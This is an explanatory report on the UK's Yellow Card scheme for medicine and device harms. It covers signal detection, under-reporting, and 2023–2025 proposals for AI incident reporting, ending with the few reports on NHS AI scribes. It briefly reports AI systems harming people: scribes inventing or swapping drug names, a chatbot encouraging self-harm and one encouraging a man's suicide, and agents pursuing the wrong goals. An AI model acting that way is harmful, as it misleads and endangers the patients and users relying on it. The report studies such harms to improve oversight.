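# The MHRA Yellow Card scheme as a model for AI incident reporting

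## How the Yellow Card scheme works, and how it came to cover software

The Yellow Card scheme is the United Kingdom's national system for reporting suspected side effects from medicines and problems with medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates both, runs the scheme, and anyone can submit a report. People concerned with AI look to it because it already accepts reports about medical software, including AI, and because regulators have used it for sixty years to learn about harms that testing before release did not reveal.

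### From thalidomide to software

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies before its makers withdrew it in 1961. Britain then had no national system for doctors to report suspected harm from a medicine. Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, set one up in 1964 (Patient Focused Laboratory Medicine Group, *The Yellow Card Scheme for laboratory medicine in vitro diagnostics*, 2026). At first only doctors could report, and they did so on yellow cards. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because it relies on people noticing a suspected harm and choosing to report it. It is one part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they are on the market.

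Patients could not report directly to the scheme until 2005, four decades after it began. The *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* had recommended the change because patients may notice things that nobody else would pass on. By the scheme's fiftieth anniversary, patients were sending only about 7% of some 25,000 drug reports a year, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*. Their share had reached 23% by 2022, excluding reports on Covid vaccines, according to *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* by Alison Cave, the MHRA's chief safety officer. In November 2025 the MHRA described the public as the scheme's largest contributors and put the total since launch at more than 1.3 million reports.

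The number of reports each year has also risen. Before the pandemic the MHRA received around 40,000 drug reports a year. In 2021 it received around 64,000, plus another 425,000 about the Covid vaccines, according to the MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, a set of slides on its methods. In 2024–25 the MHRA assessed over 101,000 reports of side effects and around 56,000 incidents with medical devices.

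Medical devices joined the scheme in the 2010s, and software got its own form in January 2023. The MHRA notice announcing the form, *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*, refers to a child who received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant after errors in prescribing, dispensing and giving the drug. The safety investigators who reviewed the case thought electronic prescribing was an effective way to reduce such errors, but warned that it might also create new ones. The MHRA asked clinicians to report any they saw, and extended the request to other software, apps and AI with a medical purpose. Its *Welcome to the Yellow Card reporting site* now lists "software, apps and artificial intelligence" among the devices that anyone can report. Software counts as a medical device because of its intended purpose, so the scheme can cover one product but not another that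 uses the same underlying technology.

### One report, step by step

The NHS's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA* defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or a wrong or delayed diagnosis and treatment. This would include a case where prescribing software in an English hospital proposes ten times the right dose for a child and a nurse catches the error before it causes harm.

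The nurse does not have to show that the software was at fault. The same goes for medicines. In its guidance, *The Yellow Card scheme*, the MHRA tells reporters that "only a suspicion is needed". For established medicines, it wants reports of all serious suspected reactions, even well-known ones. For new medicines under additional monitoring, which carry a black triangle in their leaflets, it wants reports of all suspected reactions, however mild. This low threshold makes sense because one clinician looking at one patient can rarely tell a side effect from a coincidence, and a regulator that waited for proof would learn of a new problem late, if at all. The drawback is that many reports describe events that would have happened anyway, and the MHRA has to sort these out.

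On the Yellow Card website the nurse picks "standalone software and medical device apps" from a menu. The MHRA's *How to submit a Yellow Card report* (2024) goes through the device form field by field for users of insulin pumps and glucose monitors, and the software version presumably runs along similar lines. The reporter must give:

- a name, an email address and a postcode
- the manufacturer of the device, and where the device is now
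- the dates of the incident
- whether anybody came to harm, and how
- a description of the problem

The serial number, software version, and model or brand name are all optional, but the MHRA excludes reports without a model or brand name from its search for signals. If a smartphone is part of the system, the MHRA also asks for the phone's type and the software version it is running.

Reporters also choose standard terms from an international vocabulary, so that the MHRA can group similar cases. The guide's list of common terms for diabetes equipment has nineteen entries for device faults, from cracks and leaks to flat batteries, and one of them covers software. The full vocabulary is longer, but the form's origins in hardware also show in the MHRA's request that people keep a faulty device, since a physical examination may reveal the cause. A ward can't store a program on a supplier's server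 the way it can store a pump, and the supplier may have updated the program before anyone investigates. For software, the optional version number may therefore be the most useful thing on the form.

In September 2026 the MHRA processed 97% of first reports within 24 hours, against a target of 90%. According to the MHRA's *Thank you for your report*, a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists considers reports alongside clinical trials, the medical literature and data from regulators abroad, and may consult independent expert committees.

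A device report also goes to the manufacturer, with the nurse's contact details only if the nurse has agreed. Under the MHRA's *Reporting adverse incidents involving medical devices*, the manufacturer must investigate every incident that meets the legal reporting criteria, send the MHRA a formal response and share it with the reporter. If there is a wider problem, the manufacturer can recall the product or change its design, sometimes because the MHRA has told it to act. The MHRA can also publish safety information or issue a National Patient Safety Alert to the health service. Many reports lead to none of this. According to the Government Digital Service's *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014), the MHRA still keeps a record of them in case similar reports arrive later.

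For medicines, the usual result is a change to the official product information. Cave gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The MHRA received a small number of reports from patients on warfarin who had developed calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes wounds that do not heal. These few reports were serious enough to prompt an extensive search for further evidence, and the product information now carries a warning. The case shows the value of spontaneous reporting, since the harm was rare, striking and easy to miss in a trial.

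The MHRA publishes an interactive profile of suspected reactions for each drug, but nothing similar for devices. In March 2024 an NHS doctor who researches bias in medical AI asked for UK data comparable to MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of device reports. In its reply, *FOI 24/226* (2024), the MHRA confirmed that it did not publish device reports in that way. It could supply totals by type of device and type of problem, but it held that the Enterprise Act 2002 barred it from disclosing the manufacturer, make or model. An outside researcher could therefore find out how often people had reported a type of software, but not which products they had reported.

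### Two channels, and separate routes in Scotland and Northern Ireland

The nurse's report is voluntary, but drug companies must pass on suspected reactions, and device manufacturers must report serious incidents, trends, and any corrective action on devices already sold. The MHRA guidance *Vigilance reporting requirements* calls the arrangement for devices the GB medical device vigilance system. A manufacturer may delegate the reporting but remains legally responsible for it.

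The legal duty to report applies to events that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The MHRA learns of lesser problems mainly through voluntary reports, which it wants because an apparently minor incident can matter once several similar ones have come in. Voluntary reports are also a check on manufacturers, because a manufacturer can report only what it finds out about and has an obvious interest in concluding that the customer used the product wrongly.

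The reporting route for devices also depends on where the incident happened. NHS staff in Scotland report to NHS National Services Scotland, while private facilities there report to the MHRA and the Care Inspectorate. Official guidance for Northern Ireland conflicts. The MHRA's 2023 notice on software directs health professionals to the Northern Ireland Adverse Incident Centre, but the MHRA's general guidance directs them to the Yellow Card scheme. Patients and carers can use the Yellow Card scheme directly.

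### Finding a signal

With more than a thousand drug reports arriving each week, staff cannot rely on memory to spot a pattern. They look for a signal, meaning a pattern in reports that suggests a new or changed risk and calls for investigation. The classic statistical aid is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It compares how often a given harm turns up among the reports on one product with how often it turns up among the reports on everything else:

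PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the product that name the harm, and *b* is the number of reports on the product that do not. The letters *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other products. Take a product with 200 reports, 12 of which name the harm, in a database with 40,000 reports on other products, 400 of which name it:

| | Name the harm | Do not name it | Total |
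|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other products | c = 400 | d = 39,600 | 40,000 |

The harm makes up 6% of reports on the product and 1% of reports on all other products, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 6% / 1% = 6.

A PRR of 6 is a good reason to read the 12 reports, but it doesn't show that the product is six times as dangerous as others, because the table counts reports rather than patients. The 12 cases might come from a thousand users or a million, and nobody can work out a rate without figures on exposure (how many people use a product, or how often). The ratio can also change when the danger hasn't. If users of the product sent in another 1,000 reports about a trivial complaint such as a headache, the harm would make up 12 of 1,200 reports, or 1%, and the PRR would drop from 6 to 1 even though the same 12 people had been hurt. News coverage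 can raise the PRR by prompting people to report one particular harm.

The MHRA no longer uses the PRR. Its slides, which include figures up to 2021, list the PRR as "previously used" and the Empirical Bayes Geometric Mean (EBGM), which the FDA also uses, as its replacement. The EBGM starts from a similar comparison. In the slides' example, 20 of 100 reports concern paracetamol and 10 of the 100 name a form of muscle breakdown. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 20% of those 10 reports, or 2, to mention both. If 8 do, the ratio of observed to expected is 4. The same calculation for the table above gives about 5.9, slightly below the PRR, because the product's own reports now count as part of the background.

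The second step is shrinkage, which pulls the ratio towards 1 when it is based on small numbers. A single report of a harm where 0.05 were expected gives a raw ratio of 20, which may well be due to chance. For serious reactions to established medicines, the slides give thresholds of 2.5 for the EBGM, 1.8 for a cautious lower estimate of it, and three for the number of reports.

Statistical filtering screens out about 85% of drug-event pairs, but the MHRA still looks at deaths, reactions in children and a list of especially worrying conditions, whatever their score. Each week, staff also review the previous week's fatal and serious reports. For medicines under additional monitoring, they use the score only for reference. The slides cover medicines and vaccines. For devices, the MHRA says it judges each report in the context of others, and it has published no formula for doing so.

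### What the scheme misses

Most harms are never reported to the MHRA. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared spontaneous reports with the number of adverse drug reactions found by other means, and the median under-reporting rate was 94%. The studies came from a dozen countries, so the figure describes spontaneous reporting in general and doesn't measure the Yellow Card scheme today. Severe reactions can also go unreported. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 episodes over six years, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%.

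Under-reporting is probably uneven, which does more damage than even under-reporting would, because the ratios above depend on proportions. People report what is new, dramatic or in the news, and only if they know where to send the report.

Many professionals who work with medical devices do not use the Yellow Card scheme. In early 2026 the Patient Focused Laboratory Medicine Group surveyed 321 people who work in UK medical laboratories, where the analysers and test kits all count as devices. Only 207 had heard of the scheme, and 140 of those had never used it. Among the 66 who had, 17% were satisfied with the outcome and 12% thought the manufacturer had responded well. Two respondents compared the process to a black hole. One described a threatening letter in which a supplier told the laboratory not to discuss its problems with outsiders. The percentages are rough because the group recruited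 mostly through clinical biochemistry networks and could not work out a response rate, but the respondents were trained staff whose job includes noticing when a device goes wrong.

The same paper points to a limit that more reports would not remove. The MHRA can judge a laboratory test only against its manufacturer's claims, so it can do little about a test that performs as claimed, even if that performance is too poor for the patients concerned. Batches of test chemicals also change so often that a bad one may be gone before there are enough reports to form a signal. Frequently updated software could well have the same problem.

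The most prominent criticism came in July 2020 from the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, led by Baroness Julia Cumberlege. It examined a hormonal pregnancy test, the epilepsy drug sodium valproate, and pelvic mesh implants, which left many women in severe pain. In all three cases, patients had spent years trying to get the health system to take their accounts seriously. The review called for the MHRA to be substantially revised, particularly in adverse event reporting and device regulation, and to engage more with patients.

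By spring 2026 the MHRA had finished SafetyConnect, a multi-year rebuild of the Yellow Card system. Its *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* describes the stricter surveillance rules for manufacturers that took effect in 2025 as building on the review. The MHRA has been less willing to require clinicians to report. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *Mandatory Yellow Card reporting is essential to prevent harm* argues for such a duty and warns that new technologies could put patients at risk without straightforward and reliable reporting routes.

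The MHRA set out its objections to mandatory reporting in a 2022 letter, published as *Freedom of Information request on mandatory reporting of adverse device events* (2023). It has no legal power over how health professionals behave, and it cited an international survey in which 67% of the medicines regulators that responded thought mandatory reporting had made no difference to how much professionals reported. The survey is thin evidence, because it concerned drugs and many of the regulators had not measured the effect in any detail. The practical objection is stronger. Hospital staff already log incidents in local systems, and a legal duty to enter them again on a separate website would add work without ensuring better data. The MHRA wanted to connect those systems to the Yellow Card scheme first, so that one entry would serve both, and then reconsider a legal duty.

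## Proposals for a similar system for AI, 2023 to 2025

The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about AI only where the software has a medical purpose. No British body was responsible for collecting reports about AI in general, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or a benefits system wrongly accusing people of fraud. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers in Britain and the United States proposed several ways to fill that gap. Most drew on American drug and device regulation, aviation, or several industries at once, rather than setting out to copy the Yellow Card scheme. The British researchers who examined the scheme thought its voluntary reporting was weak.

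### The first proposals

In an early academic proposal in 2023, Neel Guha and colleagues called for compulsory disclosure of adverse events, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. The term "adverse event" comes from medicine, and here it covers near misses as well as actual harm. Guha and colleagues also doubted that licences, registration and audits would achieve regulators' aims.

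In Britain, the idea began as something closer to a complaints service. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, asked the government to pilot an AI ombudsman. People who believed AI had harmed them could complain to the ombudsman, which would help resolve the complaint or direct them to the right regulator. The government could also learn from the complaints what was going wrong. The institute modelled its proposal on ombudsmen in fields such as financial services and did not mention the MHRA or the Yellow Card.

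The same briefing called for a public national repository of AI harms and failures. This would build on the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports submitted largely by volunteers. The institute also wanted compulsory reporting from developers of foundation models (general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which other companies build products). This reporting would have covered training runs, data and internal audits, so a developer could have complied without reporting any incidents.

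In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* drew on interviews with 20 experts to examine how far the US FDA's oversight of the riskiest medical devices would suit foundation models. The institute recommended that developers, and the companies deploying their models, disclose incidents and near misses. It suggested extending the duty to companies that build on the models and to professional users, such as doctors and teachers. Under its proposals, regulators would have strong powers to investigate, and companies would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. The institute also noted that the comparison is limited because the FDA mostly judges a device in a narrow context, which foundation models lack.

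The next detailed scheme came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, defined an incident as harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. They proposed three channels:

- **Mandatory:** organisations report the incidents that regulations specify.
- **Voluntary:** individuals and groups report incidents outside the scope of those regulations, following clear guidelines.
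- **Citizen:** the public, journalists and watchdogs report whatever they find.

Reports would go to an independent body, such as a government agency or professional association. A central authority would set minimum data standards, which each agency could adapt to its own field. A separate agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents and recommend changes.

Dixon and Frase took that last idea from transport, where investigative boards already do this work. They treated American healthcare more as a caution, because its voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A month later, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) made the related argument that developers and governments need to hear about failures as they emerge in the most capable models, because those models' abilities are often unpredictable.

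### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience report

In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, addressed the problem to a particular government department. Tommy Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had no central, up-to-date picture of what was going wrong with AI. The government was relying on existing regulators to apply shared principles in their own fields. Some of them would collect some reports, but Shaffer Shane thought they would probably miss the new kinds of harm that the most advanced models might cause. He feared that DSIT would lack sight of four kinds of incident:

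- failures in highly capable foundation models, such as discrimination or an AI agent pursuing the wrong goals
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits or marking exams incorrectly
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or attempts to develop biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves

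For the last of these he cited a Belgian man whom an AI system had encouraged to end his own life in 2023.

The report made three recommendations. The government should start by creating a system for reporting incidents in public services, which it could do by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. DSIT should also commission regulators and consult experts to find the most worrying gaps. Finally, DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database that would cover the most urgent gap first and might eventually take in reports from every UK regulator.

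If it did, Yellow Card reports about medical AI would presumably be among them. But the report's summary doesn't mention the Yellow Card or the MHRA, and refers only to "aviation and medicine" as industries where authorities collect and investigate incidents. It also doesn't settle whether private companies would have to report. Shaffer Shane left it to the consultation to consider who should take part and what would induce them to do so.

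As evidence of need, he cited more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. The count came from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. The database included a faked video of Keir Starmer abusing his staff, which is deliberate misuse, and Network Rail's use of facial recognition on passengers, which may have worked as intended. The count therefore shows that AI causes plenty of trouble, but it is a poor guide to how many reports a British system would receive, because that depends on what the system counts as an incident.

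The investor Ekaterina Almasque, who supported the proposal, said in Computing that the comparison with aviation and medicine had limits. She argued that AI will enter every sector, so tracking each incident will be harder, and that the government should avoid creating too much red tape. Shaffer Shane's plan partly meets this objection by starting with public services and the most urgent gap, rather than covering every kind of AI and every kind of complaint from the first day.

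In September 2025 CLTR published a report on Britain's readiness for AI emergencies, which Whittaker summarised in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The think tank now wanted the law to require AI companies to report serious incidents, and wanted the government to have emergency powers to respond.

### The Yellow Card as a warning

In *New rules?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) compared AI with three fields that Britain already regulates: medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. They examined the Yellow Card scheme and called its voluntary reporting weak, citing an estimate that around 90% of adverse drug reactions in the UK go unreported.

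Smakman and Davies were not much more impressed by what companies do when required to. Regulators often approve a medicine on condition that its maker does further safety studies. One study of cancer drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency found that companies had not completed 47% of these requirements on time. Smakman and Davies also mentioned allegations that manufacturers had withheld worrying safety data about rofecoxib, an arthritis drug, and paroxetine, an antidepressant.

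They still wanted monitoring of AI after release, because a system's behaviour can change with new data and good performance in one setting may not carry over to another. They thought regulators needed powers and duties to request information and to investigate both particular harms and longer-term effects. They did not propose a Yellow Card for AI, and thought the details of a reporting regime would have to develop over time. They also repeated the institute's call for an ombudsman.

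Under-reporting matters more when a harm is common and has many possible causes than when it is rare and striking, like calciphylaxis in patients on warfarin. Many of the harms people worry about from AI, such as poor advice or unfair decisions, are of the first kind, so an AI scheme might need a higher reporting rate than a drug scheme to learn as much.

### The proposals of 2025

In June 2025 the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, commissioned by the state's governor, recommended adverse event reporting for AI. It suggested that existing authorities might be able to deal with some of the risks that came to light, without new powers specific to AI.

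Gailmard and colleagues developed the argument more fully, proposing a system that a government agency would run, alone or with partners, to collect reports from developers and users of their products. Reporting would be compulsory at first only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary for lesser harms. They based the proposal on American systems in public health, transport and digital security.

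Gailmard and colleagues limited the compulsory part of their proposal because, if the law is vague about what companies must report, some will do the minimum and others will send so many poor reports that the agency can't find the important ones. A voluntary channel for lesser harms costs companies less and may build enough trust for them to be frank. They said a legislature would have to decide which events count, what information a report must contain, who reports and how quickly, who sees the information, and what penalties or protections apply.

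*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, November 2025) provides a way to compare all these schemes. It studies incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It breaks the choice of design into seven dimensions, without recommending a single design. The last column of this table applies these dimensions to the Yellow Card scheme.

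| Dimension | Options | Yellow Card scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Mainly learning |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments | Anyone, including companies, reports to the MHRA |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Near misses and harm events |
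| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Voluntary for the public and professionals, mandatory for companies |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Confidential: device makers get the reporter's details only with consent |
| What follows a report | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Sharing with manufacturers, some disclosure, regulatory action |

A chatbot that users can talk into recommending unsafe doses of a drug illustrates the fourth dimension. The flaw is a hazard, and it becomes a situation once the company releases the chatbot to the public. If a user gets a bad answer but checks with a pharmacist, that is a near miss, and if the user takes the dose and falls ill, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim use the word "incident" only for near misses and harm events.

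Wei and Heim also warn against using one system for both learning and accountability. People will not volunteer their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so they suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems. One could resemble the voluntary programmes of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the other could let citizens send in reports that lead to audits.

This conflict is sharper in aviation than in the Yellow Card scheme, because a pilot who reports an error may be admitting their own mistake, while a patient who reports a drug is describing somebody else's product. The aviation model therefore looks better suited to engineers inside AI companies, and the Yellow Card model to the companies' customers.

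### Who could act on a report

A Yellow Card report matters largely because the MHRA has legal powers over a defined class of products, including the power to revoke a medicine's authorisation. AI in general had no such regime. *AI regulation in the UK*, by Bollans, Llewellyn and Lewis, found no comprehensive UK law dedicated to AI as of 1 December 2025.

Many AI incident reports would have had no obvious recipient. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 briefing pointed out that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment, that central government departments often administer benefits without direct regulation, and that parts of the private sector, such as retail, have no regulator for these purposes. Existing regulators tend to look at technology at the point of use, so they might reach the employer who bought a hiring tool but not the company that built the underlying model.

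The institute proposed legislation to give regulators a common set of AI powers, including greater powers to demand information from companies. In August 2025 it was still pressing for a stronger regime and set out five tests for a planned AI bill. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), it aimed to bring AI into line with sectors such as aviation and pharmaceuticals.

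Gailmard and colleagues thought that much of the necessary power might already exist, at least in the United States. The FDA and the agencies for consumer protection and road safety have recall or enforcement powers that cover unsafe or deceptive AI products, but they lack information about where the risks arise. Reporting also suits an agency with little money, because other people identify the problems. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in the AI company Anthropic. The argument about existing powers is less persuasive for Britain, where the Ada Lovelace Institute found that regulators' powers varied greatly and that many could not make AI companies comply with the government's principles.

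Dixon and Frase offered a third answer with their investigation agency, which would publish findings and recommendations for others to act on. Shaffer Shane likewise valued reports partly because they could help government correct its own policy. So a body could be useful without the power to withdraw products.

An agency would struggle to investigate AI incidents without a right to information. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* points out that private companies hold most of the information about how these systems perform after release. A parent may have a screenshot of a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm, but the company has the model version, the full conversation and the number of similar conversations, and only the company knows how many people use the product. Without those facts, the agency can't tell whether the incident is isolated or part of a pattern. An AI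 scheme may therefore need the power to demand data more urgently than the power to order a recall.

### Users, developers and the case for both

A scheme that relied only on developers would miss harms they never hear about. In 2023, for example, the US National Eating Disorders Association took down Tessa, a chatbot meant to offer healthy eating tips, after it reportedly gave harmful advice. The person who receives such advice, or a relative, may be the only one who knows what happened next. Reports from users alone would miss most deliberate misuse, because someone trying to build a weapon will not report the attempt. Developers may see such attempts in account activity, and they also find failures in their own tests that no customer has encountered.

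Older reporting systems show the same division. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which healthcare staff most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also found some. In a study of aircraft striking wildlife, an estimated 91% of collisions were reported to the FAA. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. A second report of the same event can therefore be useful if someone matches it to the first.

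Dixon and Frase would divide the work between the channels mainly by who is reporting, while Gailmard and colleagues would divide it by severity. Wei and Heim describe two ways of organising a combined system. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, from pilots to airport employees. The FDA's reporting programme for medicines, MedWatch, instead has one main system with different forms for different reporters. The Yellow Card scheme is organised like MedWatch and already combines voluntary and compulsory reporting. Smakman and Davies's figure of 90% is therefore a reason to worry about relying on voluntary reports alone, but not to stop collecting them.

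Data from several reporting channels cannot be combined unless the channels share definitions. The AI Incident Database and its main rival, the AIAAIC Repository, both collect media reports but are hard to compare because they classify harm differently. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* would have Congress establish an official system, partly because existing collections are better suited to public accountability than to government use. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, and Whittaker notes in *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting* that countries can adopt it while adapting their responses to their own laws.

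Some harms would not be reported through any of these channels. A job applicant rejected by a biased system sees only the rejection, and the developer may never learn who got the job. Detecting this kind of discrimination requires an audit that compares a large number of decisions. A reporting scheme can prompt an audit if enough applicants become suspicious, but many will have no reason to suspect bias.

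## What the scheme has caught from medical AI, 2024 to mid-2026

Britain's Yellow Card scheme already covered AI in medicine while researchers were designing reporting systems for AI in general, so medical AI is the nearest thing to a trial of the model. So far the scheme has caught very little. The clearest figures are for AI scribes (also called ambient voice technology), which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. GPs use them widely, but the scheme received five reports about them in the year to May 2026.

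### What counts as an incident with software

According to the MHRA's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device*, a software fault is most likely to cause harm indirectly, through what a clinician or patient does, or fails to do, after relying on the output. For example, an app fails to recognise a melanoma, so its user decides not to see a specialist, or a clinical calculator gets a sum wrong and a patient receives the wrong dose. The MHRA also counts incidents in which the software is not the only thing at fault, such as when a woman types the wrong value into a contraception app and becomes pregnant, or when antivirus software makes a medical program malfunction.

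Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reproduces the shorter list of problems that the MHRA gives people filling in a Yellow Card report: imprecise results, inadequate quality controls, inadequate calibration, and false positives (the software finds a disease the patient does not have) or false negatives (it misses one the patient has).

These examples suit software whose answers can be checked later. If the melanoma app is wrong, a biopsy will eventually show it. A consultation summary is harder to check, because often the only evidence against it is the memory of the two people in the room.

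### What manufacturers must do

Stricter rules on post-market surveillance, the monitoring that manufacturers must carry out once a device is in use, took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU rules instead. According to the MHRA's guidance, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025), each manufacturer needs a written plan for collecting and analysing information on how its device performs. The plan must cover user feedback and safety problems with similar products. Manufacturers must also review the results regularly, in more detail for riskier classes of device. The rules exempt devices that a hospital makes for itself, which would include an AI tool built by its staff.

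For incidents serious enough that a manufacturer must report them, *Vigilance reporting requirements* sets out deadlines that run from the day the manufacturer learns of the incident:

- **2 calendar days** for a serious threat to public health
- **10 calendar days** for a death, or for a serious deterioration in health that the manufacturer had not anticipated
- **15 calendar days** for any other serious incident (previously 30)

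"Not anticipated" means the manufacturer's risk analysis did not cover the situation. The maker of a melanoma app will presumably have listed missed cancers as a risk, so it would have 15 days to report a missed cancer unless the patient had died. It can't wait until it has all the facts, and it must report a potentially serious fault even if a user's check prevented any harm. If the manufacturer and the MHRA disagree about whether an incident was serious, the MHRA decides.

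Manufacturers don't have to report lesser incidents one by one, but they must look for trends. They decide in advance how many incidents to expect, and tell the MHRA about any significant increase in number or severity that could change the balance of risk and benefit. One of the MHRA's examples is a rise in false positives or false negatives above the rate given in a test's instructions. A trend report should state how many devices are on the market and roughly how many users the problem affects. Yellow Card reports lack these exposure figures, so trend reports could be very useful for AI, but they depend on the manufacturer finding out that its product made mistakes.

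### From no reports to five

The MHRA was already receiving few reports about AI devices when it held a workshop on the subject in March 2025, but its account of the workshop does not include a figure.

The first figure for AI scribes appeared in Pulse, a magazine for GPs. The MHRA told Pulse that a search of the Yellow Card database had found no adverse incident reports related to them. The article is undated, but it mentions a letter that NHS England sent in June and has a reader's comment from 7 August 2025, so the search probably took place that summer. The MHRA also urged GPs to report every suspected inaccuracy and warned that scribes can hallucinate, producing plausible statements with no basis in the conversation.

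The second figure comes from data that the Health Service Journal, a publication for NHS managers, obtained and reported on 26 May 2026. The data showed five Yellow Card reports on ambient voice technology in the twelve months to the beginning of May (HSJ, 2026). According to the MHRA, they concerned scribes recording incorrect information, errors saving files, and patients' consent to the use of the product. If both searches were complete, all five reports arrived after the search that Pulse described, so the MHRA's appeal to GPs produced at most five.

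HSJ also searched the Yellow Card website for each of the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England and found only three. When HSJ asked about the other 20, the MHRA said people could use a separate form for them. It also added all 20 to the website.

Manufacturers report through a different online portal, so the five may leave out their reports. Some participants in the MHRA's workshop thought manufacturers might be reluctant to use the portal because a report could look like an admission of fault or damage their reputation.

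### Why the count cannot show whether scribes are safe

The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = consultations recorded × share with a reportable error × share of those errors that someone reports

HSJ's figure of five reports doesn't show how often scribes make errors. Suppose, for illustration, that scribes recorded a million consultations during the year. Five reports could then mean a remarkably safe product, with an error in one consultation in 200,000, if people reported every error. They could also mean an alarming one, with an error in one consultation in 100, or 10,000 errors altogether, if people reported only one error in 2,000. Most side effects of medicines go unreported too, but nobody seems to have measured the reporting rate for scribes.

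There is evidence that errors by AI scribes have reached patients' records, although the MHRA's workshop considered whether there was little to report because the AI devices in use met the required standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, described cases collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was wrongly informed that they had a disease. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

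A few cases across 27 AI scribes in use in England can't establish an error rate. But mistakes of this kind could affect treatment, so they are adverse incidents if the product is a medical device. Healthwatch found that patients were often the ones who spotted them.

### Why people may not report

Many clinicians don't know that they can report problems with AI to the Yellow Card scheme. Participants in the MHRA's workshop suspected this in 2025, and responses to a public consultation the following winter also suggested it. Hugh Harvey, who founded the health technology consultancy Hardian Health, told HSJ that people underuse the scheme partly because they haven't heard of it and partly because reporting takes effort. The MHRA seems to recognise the problem. In its 2026 *Patient safety essay competition*, the MHRA asks medical and pharmacy students for practical ways to improve the reporting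 of AI-related events through the scheme.

Lack of time is just as plausible. Doctors often adopt a scribe to save time on paperwork, and the government's ten-year health plan cites local trials in which scribes saved one to two minutes per GP appointment. Filling in a form about a single mistake could easily take more time than the scribe saved on that patient.

Doctors may also correct an error without regarding it as an incident. In a comment on Pulse's article, one GP wrote that nobody would report a slip they noticed on rereading their own first draft of a note, and asked why a draft by AI should be different. That attitude is sensible for a single note, but it deprives the MHRA of important information, because a tired doctor may miss the same wrong drug name that a careful one corrects. The definition of an adverse incident covers events that almost caused harm, but it gives a busy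 GP little help in deciding which corrections matter. Other errors may go unnoticed because the notes are fluent and look right, especially if a doctor only skims them before approving them.

The absence of products from the website is the only cause that anyone has checked directly. Its effect is uncertain. A determined reporter could use the separate form, but someone who searches for a product and doesn't find it may reasonably conclude that the scheme doesn't cover it. A rise in reports after May 2026 would suggest that the missing products had reduced reporting, although HSJ's coverage could also explain it.

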